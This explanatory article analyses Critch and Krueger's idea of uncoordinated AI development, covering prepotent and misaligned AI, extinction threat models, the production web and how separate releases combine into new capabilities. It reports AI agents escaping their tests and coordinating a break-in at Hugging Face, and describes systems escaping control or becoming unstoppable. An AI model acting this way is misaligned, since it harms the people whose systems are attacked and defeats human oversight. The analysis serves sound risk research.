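# Uncoordinated AI development: dangerous capabilities that no single team built

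## Background: two groups, two releases and one dangerous system

In uncoordinated AI development, no one team is solely responsible for producing a dangerous AI system. Several teams each release something that is not dangerous alone, such as a program, a method or a dataset, but the combination is dangerous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), lists this risk first in its classification of the ways AI could cause human extinction.

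In the example, Group A deploys a powerful AI system that manages an online platform for machine learning, the building of programs that acquire their abilities from data. The system is not a threat to humanity because it lacks one key cognitive ability. At around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm, a procedure written as code that anyone may use. Group A's system learns of the algorithm and uses it to gain the missing ability. The system is now dangerous, although neither group built a dangerous system.

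Group A's system and Group B's algorithm are both components, meaning separately released things that can become part of a larger AI system. The missing ability is a capability gap, which keeps the system below a stated danger threshold. The integrator is the person, firm or AI system that joins the components. In this example, the integrator is Group A's own system rather than a human.

Critch and Krueger do not name the missing ability in their example or explain how a system would get it from a published algorithm. They also wrote that the AI of 2020 posed no existential risk, and that they were not trying to show that a catastrophe was likely. So the example shows at most that an accident is conceivable even if each group honestly tests its own product and correctly finds it safe. Critch went further a few months later in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Andrew Critch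 on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). Critch's view, an expert's hunch given without an estimate, was that the most likely extinction risks from AI are mostly of this type, though they are hard to define and Critch did not know how to solve them.

### The danger threshold

In the example, a "dangerous" AI system is one that Critch and Krueger call prepotent, meaning that its deployment would transform the Earth in a way people could not stop. The change must be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It counts as unstoppable if no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse it, even if they all agreed that they should. Altering the change does not count as stopping it.

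Many powerful technologies are not prepotent. Critch's example in the interview was a robot salesman that goes door to door and covers the world's roofs with very cheap solar panels. It would be transformative, because it would end the need for fossil fuels and rearrange relations between states, but people could stop it by not answering the door. Electricity is a harder case. Critch thought humanity could probably give it up by unanimous agreement, but only with great difficulty, because so much else now depends on it. Such dependence is one of the main ways Critch expected AI to become unstoppable, and it doesn't require a machine that resists its owners. It also fits uncoordinated development well, because many products and firms add to it without anyone deciding on the total.

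Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might each be enough for prepotence:

- Technological autonomy is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals. A system that had it could build prepotent systems, or expand its own industry until humans were as helpless against it as animals are against human industry.
- Replication speed could let a system copy itself and use up the Earth's resources before anyone could intervene. The comparison here is with a virus, which can kill a large animal without being cleverer than the animal. It only has to get past the immune system.
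- Social acumen could let a system talk nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or by degrees.

The list explains why Critch and Krueger avoid the word "superintelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Critch and Krueger accept that such a system would probably be dangerous, but they point out that a system could threaten human survival with only some of those competences. They also note that Bostrom's reasons for thinking a superintelligence would be unstoppable assume an AI that behaves roughly like a rational agent with goals, an assumption they would rather not depend on. Critch also gave the practical reason that people who wait for superintelligence before they worry may wait too long.

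The choice of threshold matters a good deal for uncoordinated development. If one or two strong abilities are enough to make a system prepotent, a useful product may be only one ability short, and a stranger's release could supply it. A single published algorithm would rarely make that difference if danger required superiority in practically every field. The paper's definition of an "AI system" is equally loose and includes any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not their makers cooperated, so products from rival firms can together qualify as a single prepotent system.

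Prepotent AI is not necessarily harmful. An unstoppable system could build clinics and schools all over the world and do it well, although Critch thought that even an attempt at this would be dangerous. Critch and Krueger therefore add a narrower category, misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI. Alignment usually means that a system acts in accordance with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, but people disagree about where poor alignment becomes misalignment. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if deploying it would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive.

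This definition is concrete, but oddly, an unstoppable system that kept humanity alive in misery would not count as misaligned. Critch conceded in the interview that "unsurvivable" would have been the better word and said that some early readers had preferred "misaligned". In a footnote to the definition, Critch and Krueger leave a deeper question open: if one AI system builds another that makes the Earth uninhabitable, did the first system "bring about" the result? The question is hard to leave open for a system with parts from several teams, because explaining who produced the danger requires deciding which earlier steps count.

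### When the event happens

A system can cross the threshold after its release. Critch and Krueger allow for this with the idea of a deployment event, which covers two cases: people deploy a system that is already prepotent, or a system already in use becomes prepotent. They treat the cases alike because humanity loses control in both. The same rule applies to transformative AI and to MPAI. Since every MPAI is prepotent and every prepotent system is transformative, the dates must fall in a fixed order, though they may coincide:

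T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(MPAI)

After the date on the left, people face an enormous change that they might still undo. Once the system is prepotent, they can no longer stop or reverse the change, but they may have some power to direct it. From the date on the right, they cannot prevent extinction, though the last death might come many years later.

In the example, Group A launches its system on one day and Group B publishes its algorithm on another. The deployment event happens on a third day, when the system takes up the algorithm, and neither group needs to do anything unusual that day. A safety review at Group A's launch would have correctly cleared the system. To have a chance of catching the problem, a review would have had to either consider what the system might later find or continue after launch.

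### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger offer what they call the human fragility argument for thinking that a prepotent system would kill everyone rather than merely change the world.

1. Humans survive only within narrow physical limits. They need oxygen, liquid water, a certain range of temperature and air pressure, low radiation, air and water free of many poisons, and food of great chemical complexity.
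2. Machines tolerate much more. Engineers already build machines that work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, so a change that is fatal to people need not interfere with the machines that cause it.
3. A prepotent system, by definition, changes the Earth on a global scale, and humans cannot stop or reverse the change.
4. Many such changes, if they go on compounding, would eventually breach one of the limits. Any particular route to disaster is unlikely, but there are many routes, and one is enough.
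5. A prepotent system is therefore likely to be fatal if nobody has made an effort to render it safe. More and better coordinated effort lowers the risk.

The argument draws most of its force from the number of possible routes to extinction. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that human survival depends on 20 separate conditions and that an unstoppable change has an independent 5% chance of breaching each one. The chance that all 20 hold is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of extinction is about 64%, even though no single danger looks alarming. The argument also depends on the change being unstoppable. People who notice that they are damaging the atmosphere can in principle stop, and Critch's hope about climate change was based on that possibility.

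The argument's main weakness is that the calculation treats the 20 conditions as independent, which they would not be if developers had built the system to keep people alive. A system that protected the oxygen supply for that reason would probably protect the water too. Critch and Krueger make a similar assumption when they compare an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system with an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. Nobody selects planets for human comfort, whereas developers train their AI systems largely on material that people produced, test them with people and withdraw the ones that behave badly. This must improve humanity's odds to some degree, but nobody knows by how much for a system that powerful, and the fragility of the human body has no bearing on that question.

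Critch and Krueger recognise the problem and qualify the argument themselves. They write that the chance of survival depends on the distribution from which the system comes, which depends in turn on how much coordinated effort humanity puts into safety. If the whole research community worked on preserving human life, people might be able to hand control of the Earth to a prepotent system and survive. Critch and Krueger take no position on whether less care would be enough. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, according to which catastrophic failure is to be expected in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. But they also cite studies of highly reliable organisations, some of which have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. Critch was more pessimistic in conversation with the Future of Life Institute. He held that almost any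 prepotent AI that people could conceivably make would be unsurvivable, but allowed that aligning one might turn out to be easy.

Critch and Krueger conclude that the combined system is relatively likely to be misaligned, because nobody has made a coordinated effort to align it. This conclusion is a little hasty, since Group A may have worked hard on the safety of its own system, and the results might carry over once the system has its new ability. They might not, because Group A designed and tested its safeguards on a system that lacked the ability, and a safeguard that worked only because the system could not do something no longer works once it can. We would need experiments to find out whether good behaviour survives a jump in capability. The fragility argument supports the more modest but still serious conclusion that if the combined system is prepotent, nobody can undo its release or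 has checked whether humans can live with it.

### Components in present-day terms

The 2020 example speaks only of a "system" and an "algorithm". The components that developers release today have more specific names.

A model is a program that has learned to do something from examples. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, often many billions, until the program's output fits the data. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and they determine nearly everything the model can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's permission or knowledge.

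Some firms keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI does with its main GPT models and Anthropic with Claude. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. "Open source" is a stricter term. In ordinary software it refers to code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. For models, Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserved it for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights. Few well-known releases go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Without it, a model is harder to study or reproduce, but the weights are usually enough for someone who wants to combine the model with something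 else. Group B's algorithm is a different kind of component, because a method can come with no weights and still improve many models, including ones its author has never heard of.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, usually at a small fraction of the cost of the original training, and it can add an ability or remove a restraint that the first developer put in.

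A model alone only turns an input into an output. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. A scaffold turns a model into an agent; it is the software around the model that supplies memory and tools and runs the model in a loop. The scaffold gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model replies with a next action, such as a web search or a command to run code. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the task is finished or something stops the loop. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent can install to do something new. An agent that finds and installs a stranger's skill therefore repeats on a small scale what Group A's system did with Group B's algorithm.

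Since 2020, agents have begun to do part of the leading laboratories' research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, while people still set the priorities and decided which systems to deploy. Capable open-weight models are also public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best of them on 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed public model had first reached only 93 days earlier.

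## What counts as uncoordinated development

Taken literally, Critch and Krueger's definition of uncoordinated development, that no one team is solely responsible for the dangerous system, covers too much. It would include a system that two laboratories built together under contract, since neither was solely responsible for it. It might even include nearly every modern AI system, because all developers rely on methods that other people published. The example of Groups A and B suggests something narrower, which four conditions can make explicit:

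1. Separate groups: at least two groups contribute to the system, and they have no joint plan to build it.
2. Safe parts: each group's contribution, without the others, stays below a stated danger threshold.
3. Dangerous whole: the combination crosses that threshold.
4. No sole producer: no one group is solely responsible for the result.

Only the "no sole producer" condition comes directly from Critch and Krueger's definition. The other conditions generalise their example and their remark that the groups "failed to coordinate on the combined impact" of their decisions. Critch and Krueger never explicitly say that Group B's algorithm was safe alone, but the example only makes sense if it was.

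Their danger threshold is a system that humanity could neither stop nor survive. The conditions work just as well with a lower threshold, such as the ability to carry out a specific kind of cyberattack, provided somebody states it before looking at the case. Researchers can run experiments with a lower threshold like this, which they can't do with human extinction.

The phrase "without the others" needs some care, because no component does anything in isolation. An algorithm needs at least a computer, and usually a model as well. So let W be everything that was already available before either group's release, let D be the danger of the worst system that a given stock of components can form, and let T be the threshold. The conditions on the parts and the whole are then:

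D(W + A) < T, D(W + B) < T, and D(W + A + B) ≥ T

W should be the world before both releases. If it were the world just before the last release, whichever of Group A's system and Group B's algorithm came out last would look like the dangerous one, because W would already contain the other. But W can't go back indefinitely, since with a baseline of 1950 every AI system would be the joint work of thousands of strangers. In Critch and Krueger's example the releases come "around the same time", which suggests that W should leave out only those releases whose makers could still have talked to one another. Under this limit, a laboratory that builds a dangerous model from methods published years ago fails the safe-parts condition, because its own work takes the danger past T.

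"Group" and "joint plan" also need definitions. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as one stakeholder if it is organised well enough internally for an AI system to model it as a single person, but they leave open when an institution meets that standard. An easier test is whether someone has authority over both teams. Two departments of one firm count as one group because a manager above them could order them to test their products together, even if no manager ever does. A joint plan is an agreement to build the combined system. Knowing about each other's work is not enough, and Critch and Krueger allow that some members of both groups might foresee the danger.

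The most difficult word is "responsible". Critch and Krueger use it to mean having developed the system, which is separate from moral blame and legal liability. They are inconsistent about how much responsibility is enough. Their definition uses "solely", but the corresponding question in their classification uses "primarily". If Group A did nine-tenths of the work, it would be primarily but not solely responsible, so the case would count as uncoordinated development only under the "solely" wording. "Solely" seems the better choice, because a group that did most of the work may still have been unable to test the combination.

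### Five questions in a fixed order

Critch and Krueger's classification is a decision tree, meant to cover every way in which a misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, could come into use. Since they wrote for AI developers, each question concerns the people who built the system:

1. Uncoordinated development: was there no single team primarily responsible for developing the technology? If there was one, the remaining questions are about that team.
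2. Unrecognized prepotence: did the team fail to recognise that the system was unstoppable, or would become so?
3. Unrecognized misalignment: did the team fail to recognise that people could not survive the system? A team might knowingly build a prepotent system to do the world some permanent good and overestimate how well it had aligned it.
4. Involuntary deployment: did the event happen without the team's permission? The team might release the system by accident, hackers or soldiers might take it, or the system might find its own way out. Something might also turn a system that is already in use into MPAI.
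5. Voluntary deployment: in all other cases, the team permitted the event. It might be indifferent to human survival, hope to threaten its enemies with the system, or have fallen for a morally confusing argument, possibly one that an AI system produced.

The Group A case also fits two of the later classes. Critch and Krueger describe a form of unrecognized prepotence that they call "deployment, then prepotence", in which a system becomes prepotent only after launch, to its developers' surprise. The developers may know too little about how the system interacts with the world, give too little attention to what they know, or fail to work out what those interactions will lead to. Any of these could be true of Group A.

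Involuntary deployment includes "conversion by uncontrolled interactions", in which a released system becomes MPAI through interactions that its developers did not adequately control. Taking up a stranger's algorithm is surely an uncontrolled interaction. Which of the two classes applies depends on what Group A knew, because in Critch and Krueger's examples of involuntary deployment, the developers see the event coming.

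So the accident counts as uncoordinated development only because the question about a single team comes first in the tree. If the question about prepotence came first, the same accident would count as unrecognized prepotence.

The order is reasonable because all the later questions are about what "the team" knew or wanted, and with two teams they may have no answer. Group B might have understood exactly what its algorithm would do for a system like Group A's, while Group A had never heard of Group B. Critch and Krueger suggest "uncoordinated" as the better description whenever the developers are too disorganised to have a clear consensus about the danger. But anyone who stops at the first "yes" may overlook that Group A could have limited what its system learned from strangers, which is the obvious remedy if one treats the case as involuntary deployment.

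### Diffusion of responsibility

Three years later, Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, kept the question about a single group at the top of a new classification but applied it to a wider range of harms, covering any harm that AI does on the scale of a whole society, even if it falls far short of extinction. They borrowed the method from safety engineers, who start with the failure they want to avoid and divide it by yes-or-no tests until they have covered every possibility. Critch and Russell admit that complete coverage is easy to achieve, since even a useless test, such as whether a harm happens on a prime-numbered day of the month, would cover every case. They sorted by accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

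Critch and Russell first ask whether a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm belongs to Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". The other five types assume a unified creator and cover harms that are bigger than the creator expected, worse than the creator expected, foreseen but ignored, inflicted on purpose by criminals, or inflicted on purpose by states. Critch and Russell regard Type 1 partly as a hedge against gaps in the other types.

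Type 1 covers the use of a technology as well as its creation. In one of their stories, scientists publish an algorithm that predicts things about a person from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police also use the algorithm, so they suspect and arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests feeds back into the predictions, creating a cycle of discrimination that nobody intended.

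A single team of scientists created that algorithm, so a strict answer to the opening question would exclude the story from Type 1. Critch and Russell's wording is a little loose, since the question mentions only creation while their description of the type says "creation or use". The story is a good example of diffused responsibility, but it isn't uncoordinated development, because the algorithm is one component with many users and never gains an ability from anyone else's release.

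### The production web

Another of their stories, which Critch first told in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), comes much closer. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing software firms turn it into assistants for managers, and the assistants soon do the managers' jobs. One firm makes an engineering version that can also upgrade the management software. Companies that keep humans in charge can't match the speed or prices of those that don't, so nearly all of them automate or close. In time, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need. Critch calls this closed loop the production web.

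For years people live well on the web's cheap goods. By the time they agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for their basic needs, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen are running out. In the 2021 version, humanity dies. In the 2023 version, a shutdown followed by decades of hardship is also possible, which would mean the web was not prepotent.

If the web really is unstoppable, the story meets all four conditions. The companies have no joint plan, and none of them could threaten humanity alone. Together they can keep an economy going without people, which no member can do alone. There is also no sole producer, because in Critch's 2021 account each of the many agents plays a significant role and none is "primarily causally responsible". Critch and Krueger had already classed a self-sustaining machine economy as uncoordinated development in 2020.

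Either Group A or Group B could have prevented the accident by holding back its release, but no company in the web could have prevented the outcome, because a competitor would have taken its place. To make this point, Critch told the story in three versions that all end the same way. Companies automate management first in one and engineering first in another, and in the last the banks also automate instead of dropping out. Critch concluded that competitive pressure explains the outcome as well as any list of companies does, and that correcting or shutting down one company or one AI system might not change it.

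The story qualifies even if the companies are slightly misaligned with their owners, because the safe-parts condition only requires that each company alone be too weak to threaten humanity, however well or badly it serves its owners. One may object that bad software is enough to explain the story, since the owners have to breathe and a company that served them faithfully would presumably not use up the oxygen. The misalignment could arise if each board, to keep up with its rivals, told its automated chief executive to stop checking decisions with the board. Every company would then drift a little from what its owners want.

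### The flash crash of 2010

Critch and Russell also give a real example of diffused responsibility. On 6 May 2010, interactions between many companies' trading programs took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell more than 600 points in 15 minutes and finished the day down 347, the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported.

Observers disagreed about how many parties were to blame for the flash crash of May 2010. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the agency that regulates US futures markets, concluded that "there was no one culprit". But Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, also described how one firm used a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion in a market already short of buyers, after which the trouble spread from one market to the next. The finance professor James Angel mostly blamed the seller, telling the Los Angeles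 Times that it was "a case of sloppy order execution". Press reports widely identified the seller as the investment firm Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the firm replied that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt anything. Market data in *The Flash Crash* show far more traders, 15,422 in all, of whom only 16 were classed as high-frequency.

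Even if no one was solely responsible for the crash, it is doubtful that a new capability arose. The programs could buy and sell both before and after the crash. "Capability" seems the wrong word for their combined power to destroy a trillion dollars in minutes, which none had alone, because no person or machine could have used it to carry out a task.

The answer would change if the threshold were an effect, such as a loss of a given size, because the programs together did cause the loss. Critch and Krueger's threshold is largely about effects, but the crash falls far short of it, because people were able to intervene and the market soon made up most of the losses. They mention the crash only as an analogy for how automated systems with competing owners might act faster than people can coordinate. The crash is good evidence that separately built programs can together do damage that no owner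 intended, but weak evidence that they can combine into something with a new ability.

### Joint plans, races and malicious integrators

Suppose three firms agree to build a system from modules that are dangerous only in combination. No firm is the sole producer, but the firms have a joint plan, so they can test the assembled system before they release it. Under Critch and Krueger's later questions, they would count as a single team. If they overlooked the danger, the case would be one of unrecognized prepotence. The plan has to be about the combination. Firms that agree only on a common format for exchanging data have made their products easier to combine, but they haven't planned any particular combination.

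A race between two laboratories to build the most powerful model counts as uncoordinated development only if one laboratory's system gets the ability it lacked from something the other released. Otherwise, the winner's system crosses the threshold without the loser's help, so it has one producer, even though the laboratories are uncoordinated in the everyday sense. Critch and Krueger list races separately, as a social condition that makes several kinds of accident more likely, including uncoordinated development, because competing teams are tempted to divert resources from safety.

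A malicious integrator is harder to classify. A terrorist group might download a model from one developer and a tool from another, knowing that they are dangerous together, and combine them. The developers had no joint plan and their products were safe alone, so the classification depends on whether the terrorists are the sole producer. They made neither part and needed both. But they chose the parts because they were dangerous together, and most people would say that a bomb-maker, not the chemical suppliers, made the bomb. So "responsible" in the definition must take account of knowledge and purpose, not just whether someone made a necessary contribution. Critch and Krueger's category of voluntary deployment covers groups like this one.

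Suppose a start-up, rather than terrorists, joins the same two parts into a useful product without knowing what the combination can do. If the definition says "primarily", the start-up is the developer because it assembled the system, and the case is unrecognized prepotence. If it says "solely", the system is arguably the two suppliers' work too, and the case is uncoordinated development. Critch and Krueger's example doesn't help here, because its integrator is an AI system. The better answer probably depends on whether ordinary testing before launch would have revealed the danger. If so, the start-up looks much more like a single careless developer.

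### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for open-source AI. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

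Two staff members of the AI research institute METR and a contractor for Redwood Research then investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the investigators' figures, Satter reported for Reuters, and the company wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed" in its own statement.

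This case had a single developer, so it doesn't count as uncoordinated development, even though hundreds of agents contributed and no person had planned their cooperation. OpenAI owned the agents and was running the tests from which they escaped. "Uncoordinated" describes separate groups of developers, regardless of how well their agents work together. In Critch and Russell's scheme, a similar event with society-wide harm would also have a unified creator. It might count as harm bigger than the creator expected, and one of their examples of that type is a laboratory leak.

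Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident on 29 September. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). These allegations concern legal liability, which is not the same as having produced a system, but both suits target the one company that controlled all the agents.

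The incident is evidence that agents can organise a large joint effort without instructions. It would have been much closer to the Group A case if the agents had come from several companies with no joint plan, and no company's agents could have broken in alone.

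## How separate releases combine into a new capability

How easily safe parts can form a dangerous whole depends on how their abilities combine. With C(A) as shorthand for D(W + A), the danger that release A makes possible on top of existing technology, the threshold condition reads:

C(A) < T, C(B) < T, and C(A with B) ≥ T

Several relations between A and B can satisfy it, and they differ in how much warning a test of the separate parts would give.

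### Sums, substitutes and complements

On a scale of dangerous ability where existing technology scores 0 and the threshold T is 10, a release that scores 6 and another that scores 5 would cross the threshold together. This assumes that abilities simply add up, giving a total of 11. But two releases can only reach 10 this way if at least one scores 5 or more alone, so anyone who tested both would notice that one was already at least halfway to the threshold.

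Substitutes do the same job. If two translation programs score 6 and 5, together they score about 6, because a user will pick the better one. Any number of pure substitutes combined will still miss a threshold that each of them misses alone.

Complements add more together than the sum of what each adds alone. In the extreme case, each is useless without the other, like a lock and its key. Each can then score 0 when tested alone, while the pair scores 20. Group B's algorithm in Critch and Krueger's example is presumably close to this extreme, since an algorithm does very little without a capable system to run it.

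The economics of complements is older than modern AI. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. A product in the model requires n tasks. Each worker has a skill q, the share of the product's value that survives the worker's task on average. Apart from the contribution of capital, expected output per worker is proportional to:

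q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Because the tasks' success rates multiply, improving one task helps the whole process more when the other tasks go well. Suppose a process has 20 tasks, and someone publishes a method that raises the success rate of the last one from 50% to 99%. If the other 19 tasks each succeed 90% of the time, the method raises the success rate of the whole process from about 7% to 13%. If they each succeed 99% of the time, it raises it from about 41% to 82%. A published improvement therefore helps most whoever already has the strongest system, and a publisher who tests the method on an ordinary system can underestimate its effect.

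*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves, in a setting closer to AI agents, that safe systems can combine into an unsafe one. It describes a system by its abilities and the rules by which some abilities make others available. The proof needs only three abilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give f. A system with only u₁ or only u₂ can't reach f, but a system with both can. This could not happen if every rule required only one ability, because every ability the combined system could reach would already be within reach of one of its parts.

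Spera acknowledges that the example is minimal and that logicians and security engineers have long known the phenomenon. The more informative finding is that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks contained a step that needed several abilities at once. Spera's company has a provisional patent on the methods, so it stands to benefit if the problem is common. The runs were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that complementary abilities are normal in agent software, but it doesn't measure how often a combination is dangerous.

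Complementarity can also delay dangerous capabilities. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that faster economic growth requires AI to remove the vast majority of the weak links in production, which delays the large gains. The same reasoning applies to a dangerous ability with many ingredients. If a system lacks five necessary abilities, a release that supplies one still leaves it four short, and most releases will leave such gaps. But the fourth release may look as harmless as the first, and the fifth then completes the set. Jones also points out that weak links may bring the risks forward even as they hold back the benefits, because an attacker only has to damage one link. Destroying a system may therefore take far fewer abilities than running it.

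### A twenty-step task

A task with 20 steps, all of which have to succeed, illustrates the effect. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. If T is set at completing the task half the time, this system is well below T. An algorithm that corrects errors is also below T, because it can't complete any tasks on its own. But if the algorithm raises the system's reliability to 99% per step, the combination completes the task with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, which is well above T.

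On a test of single steps, the same change would look like a gain of nine percentage points. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round and ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level s. With a success rate of p per step, the answer is about:

ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 50%, this gives 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the manageable task about ten times longer.

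Algorithms of this kind exist. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe one called MAKER, which most of them developed at the AI laboratory of Cognizant, an IT services company. It works as follows:

1. MAKER divides a task into single steps and gives each one to a fresh call of a language model, with only the information needed for that step.
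2. It asks for the same step several times and treats the answers as votes. An answer wins once it is k votes ahead of every other.
3. It discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, since these are often signs that the model has become confused.

If the correct answer competes with one wrong answer, which is the worst case, the chance that the correct one wins is:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

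For p = 90% and k = 2, this comes to 98.8%, and each step takes about 2.4 answers on average. A 20-step task then succeeds 78% of the time instead of 12%. With k = 3, each step needs about 3.7 answers and the success rate rises to 97%. Kremer assumed that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. That assumption fails with voting, because several unreliable answers can replace one reliable answer, and extra copies of a model cost much less than extra chefs.

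Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Ordinary language models fail after a few hundred moves at most. MAKER made every move correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI. One company's published method gave another company's product an ability it lacked. The method also works with open-weight models, and the team estimated that one of these would be the cheapest model for the task.

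The puzzle was a favourable case for MAKER. The prompt contained the strategy, two answers could be compared letter by letter, and a short conventional program can solve it. MAKER therefore reliably carried out a known plan but added no new ideas. A dangerous project whose steps nobody can list in advance would also require working out what to do, and it isn't clear that voting would help much with that.

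### Independence

The figures of 12% and 82% assume that errors are independent, meaning that a failure at one step does not change the chance of failure at another. Without that assumption, a system that averages 90% success per step could complete anywhere from 0% to 90% of its tasks. A system that fails at every step on one day in ten, and at none on the other nine, completes 90% of its tasks, and error correction would help it little. A system that always succeeds at 18 of the steps and always fails at the other two completes no tasks.

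Voting can't correct the second system's errors on the two hard steps, because all the votes on those steps would be wrong. Voting works only if repeated attempts at the same step go wrong in different ways or at different times. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and no step went wrong both times. During the full puzzle, they did find some steps with repeated errors. When they kept the long and badly formatted answers, there were more of these steps than chance would explain. One step needed 18 rounds of voting.

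Sinha and colleagues tested a different part of the assumption, that the error rate stays constant over a long task. They gave language models a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models handled the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best one in the main test, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, its reliability would be about 95% per turn, noticeably worse than its near-perfect start.

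To find out why, the team inserted false answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not. If early errors cause later ones, an algorithm that catches the early ones helps more than the simple formula suggests, since it also prevents some of the later ones. MAKER may have avoided the problem by giving each call only the current position and the previous move.

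*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for every minute a task would take a human. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual success curves can't establish this. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the tasks still under way are mostly easy, so the risk appears to fall even when it is constant within every task.

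Zhao then ran four experiments with two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. Most of the effect on one model, and about half on the other, seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Raising a system's reliability on short tasks to the 20th power will therefore probably overestimate what the system can do. In a safety test, that error is on the cautious side. It would be more worrying to measure a system without error correction and assume that it will keep failing at long tasks.

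### Post-training enhancements

Error correction by voting is a post-training enhancement, an improvement made after a model's main training. These enhancements are the components most likely to come from people unconnected to the model's developer, since developing one doesn't require the computing power to train a large model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to measure them. It sorted the techniques of the time into five types and compared them by estimating how much extra training would have had the same effect.

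They call this quantity the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C scores 60% on a test, and with the enhancement it scores 70%. If a model without the enhancement would need an amount C′ to reach 70%, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement is worth as much, on that test, as five times the training compute. The five types, with one example of each, are:

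- Tools: a model that Davidson and colleagues' sources had trained to use a web browser gained more than 13 on a test of question answering.
- Prompting: asking a model to work through a problem step by step was worth more than 9 on many tests.
- Scaffolding: an agent program that let a model divide up its work and learn from mistakes was worth more than 10 on a programming test.
- Solution choice: a second model that picked the best of 100 attempted answers was worth more than 26 in mathematics.
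- Data: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth more than 67 in mathematics and about 5 in science and engineering more broadly.

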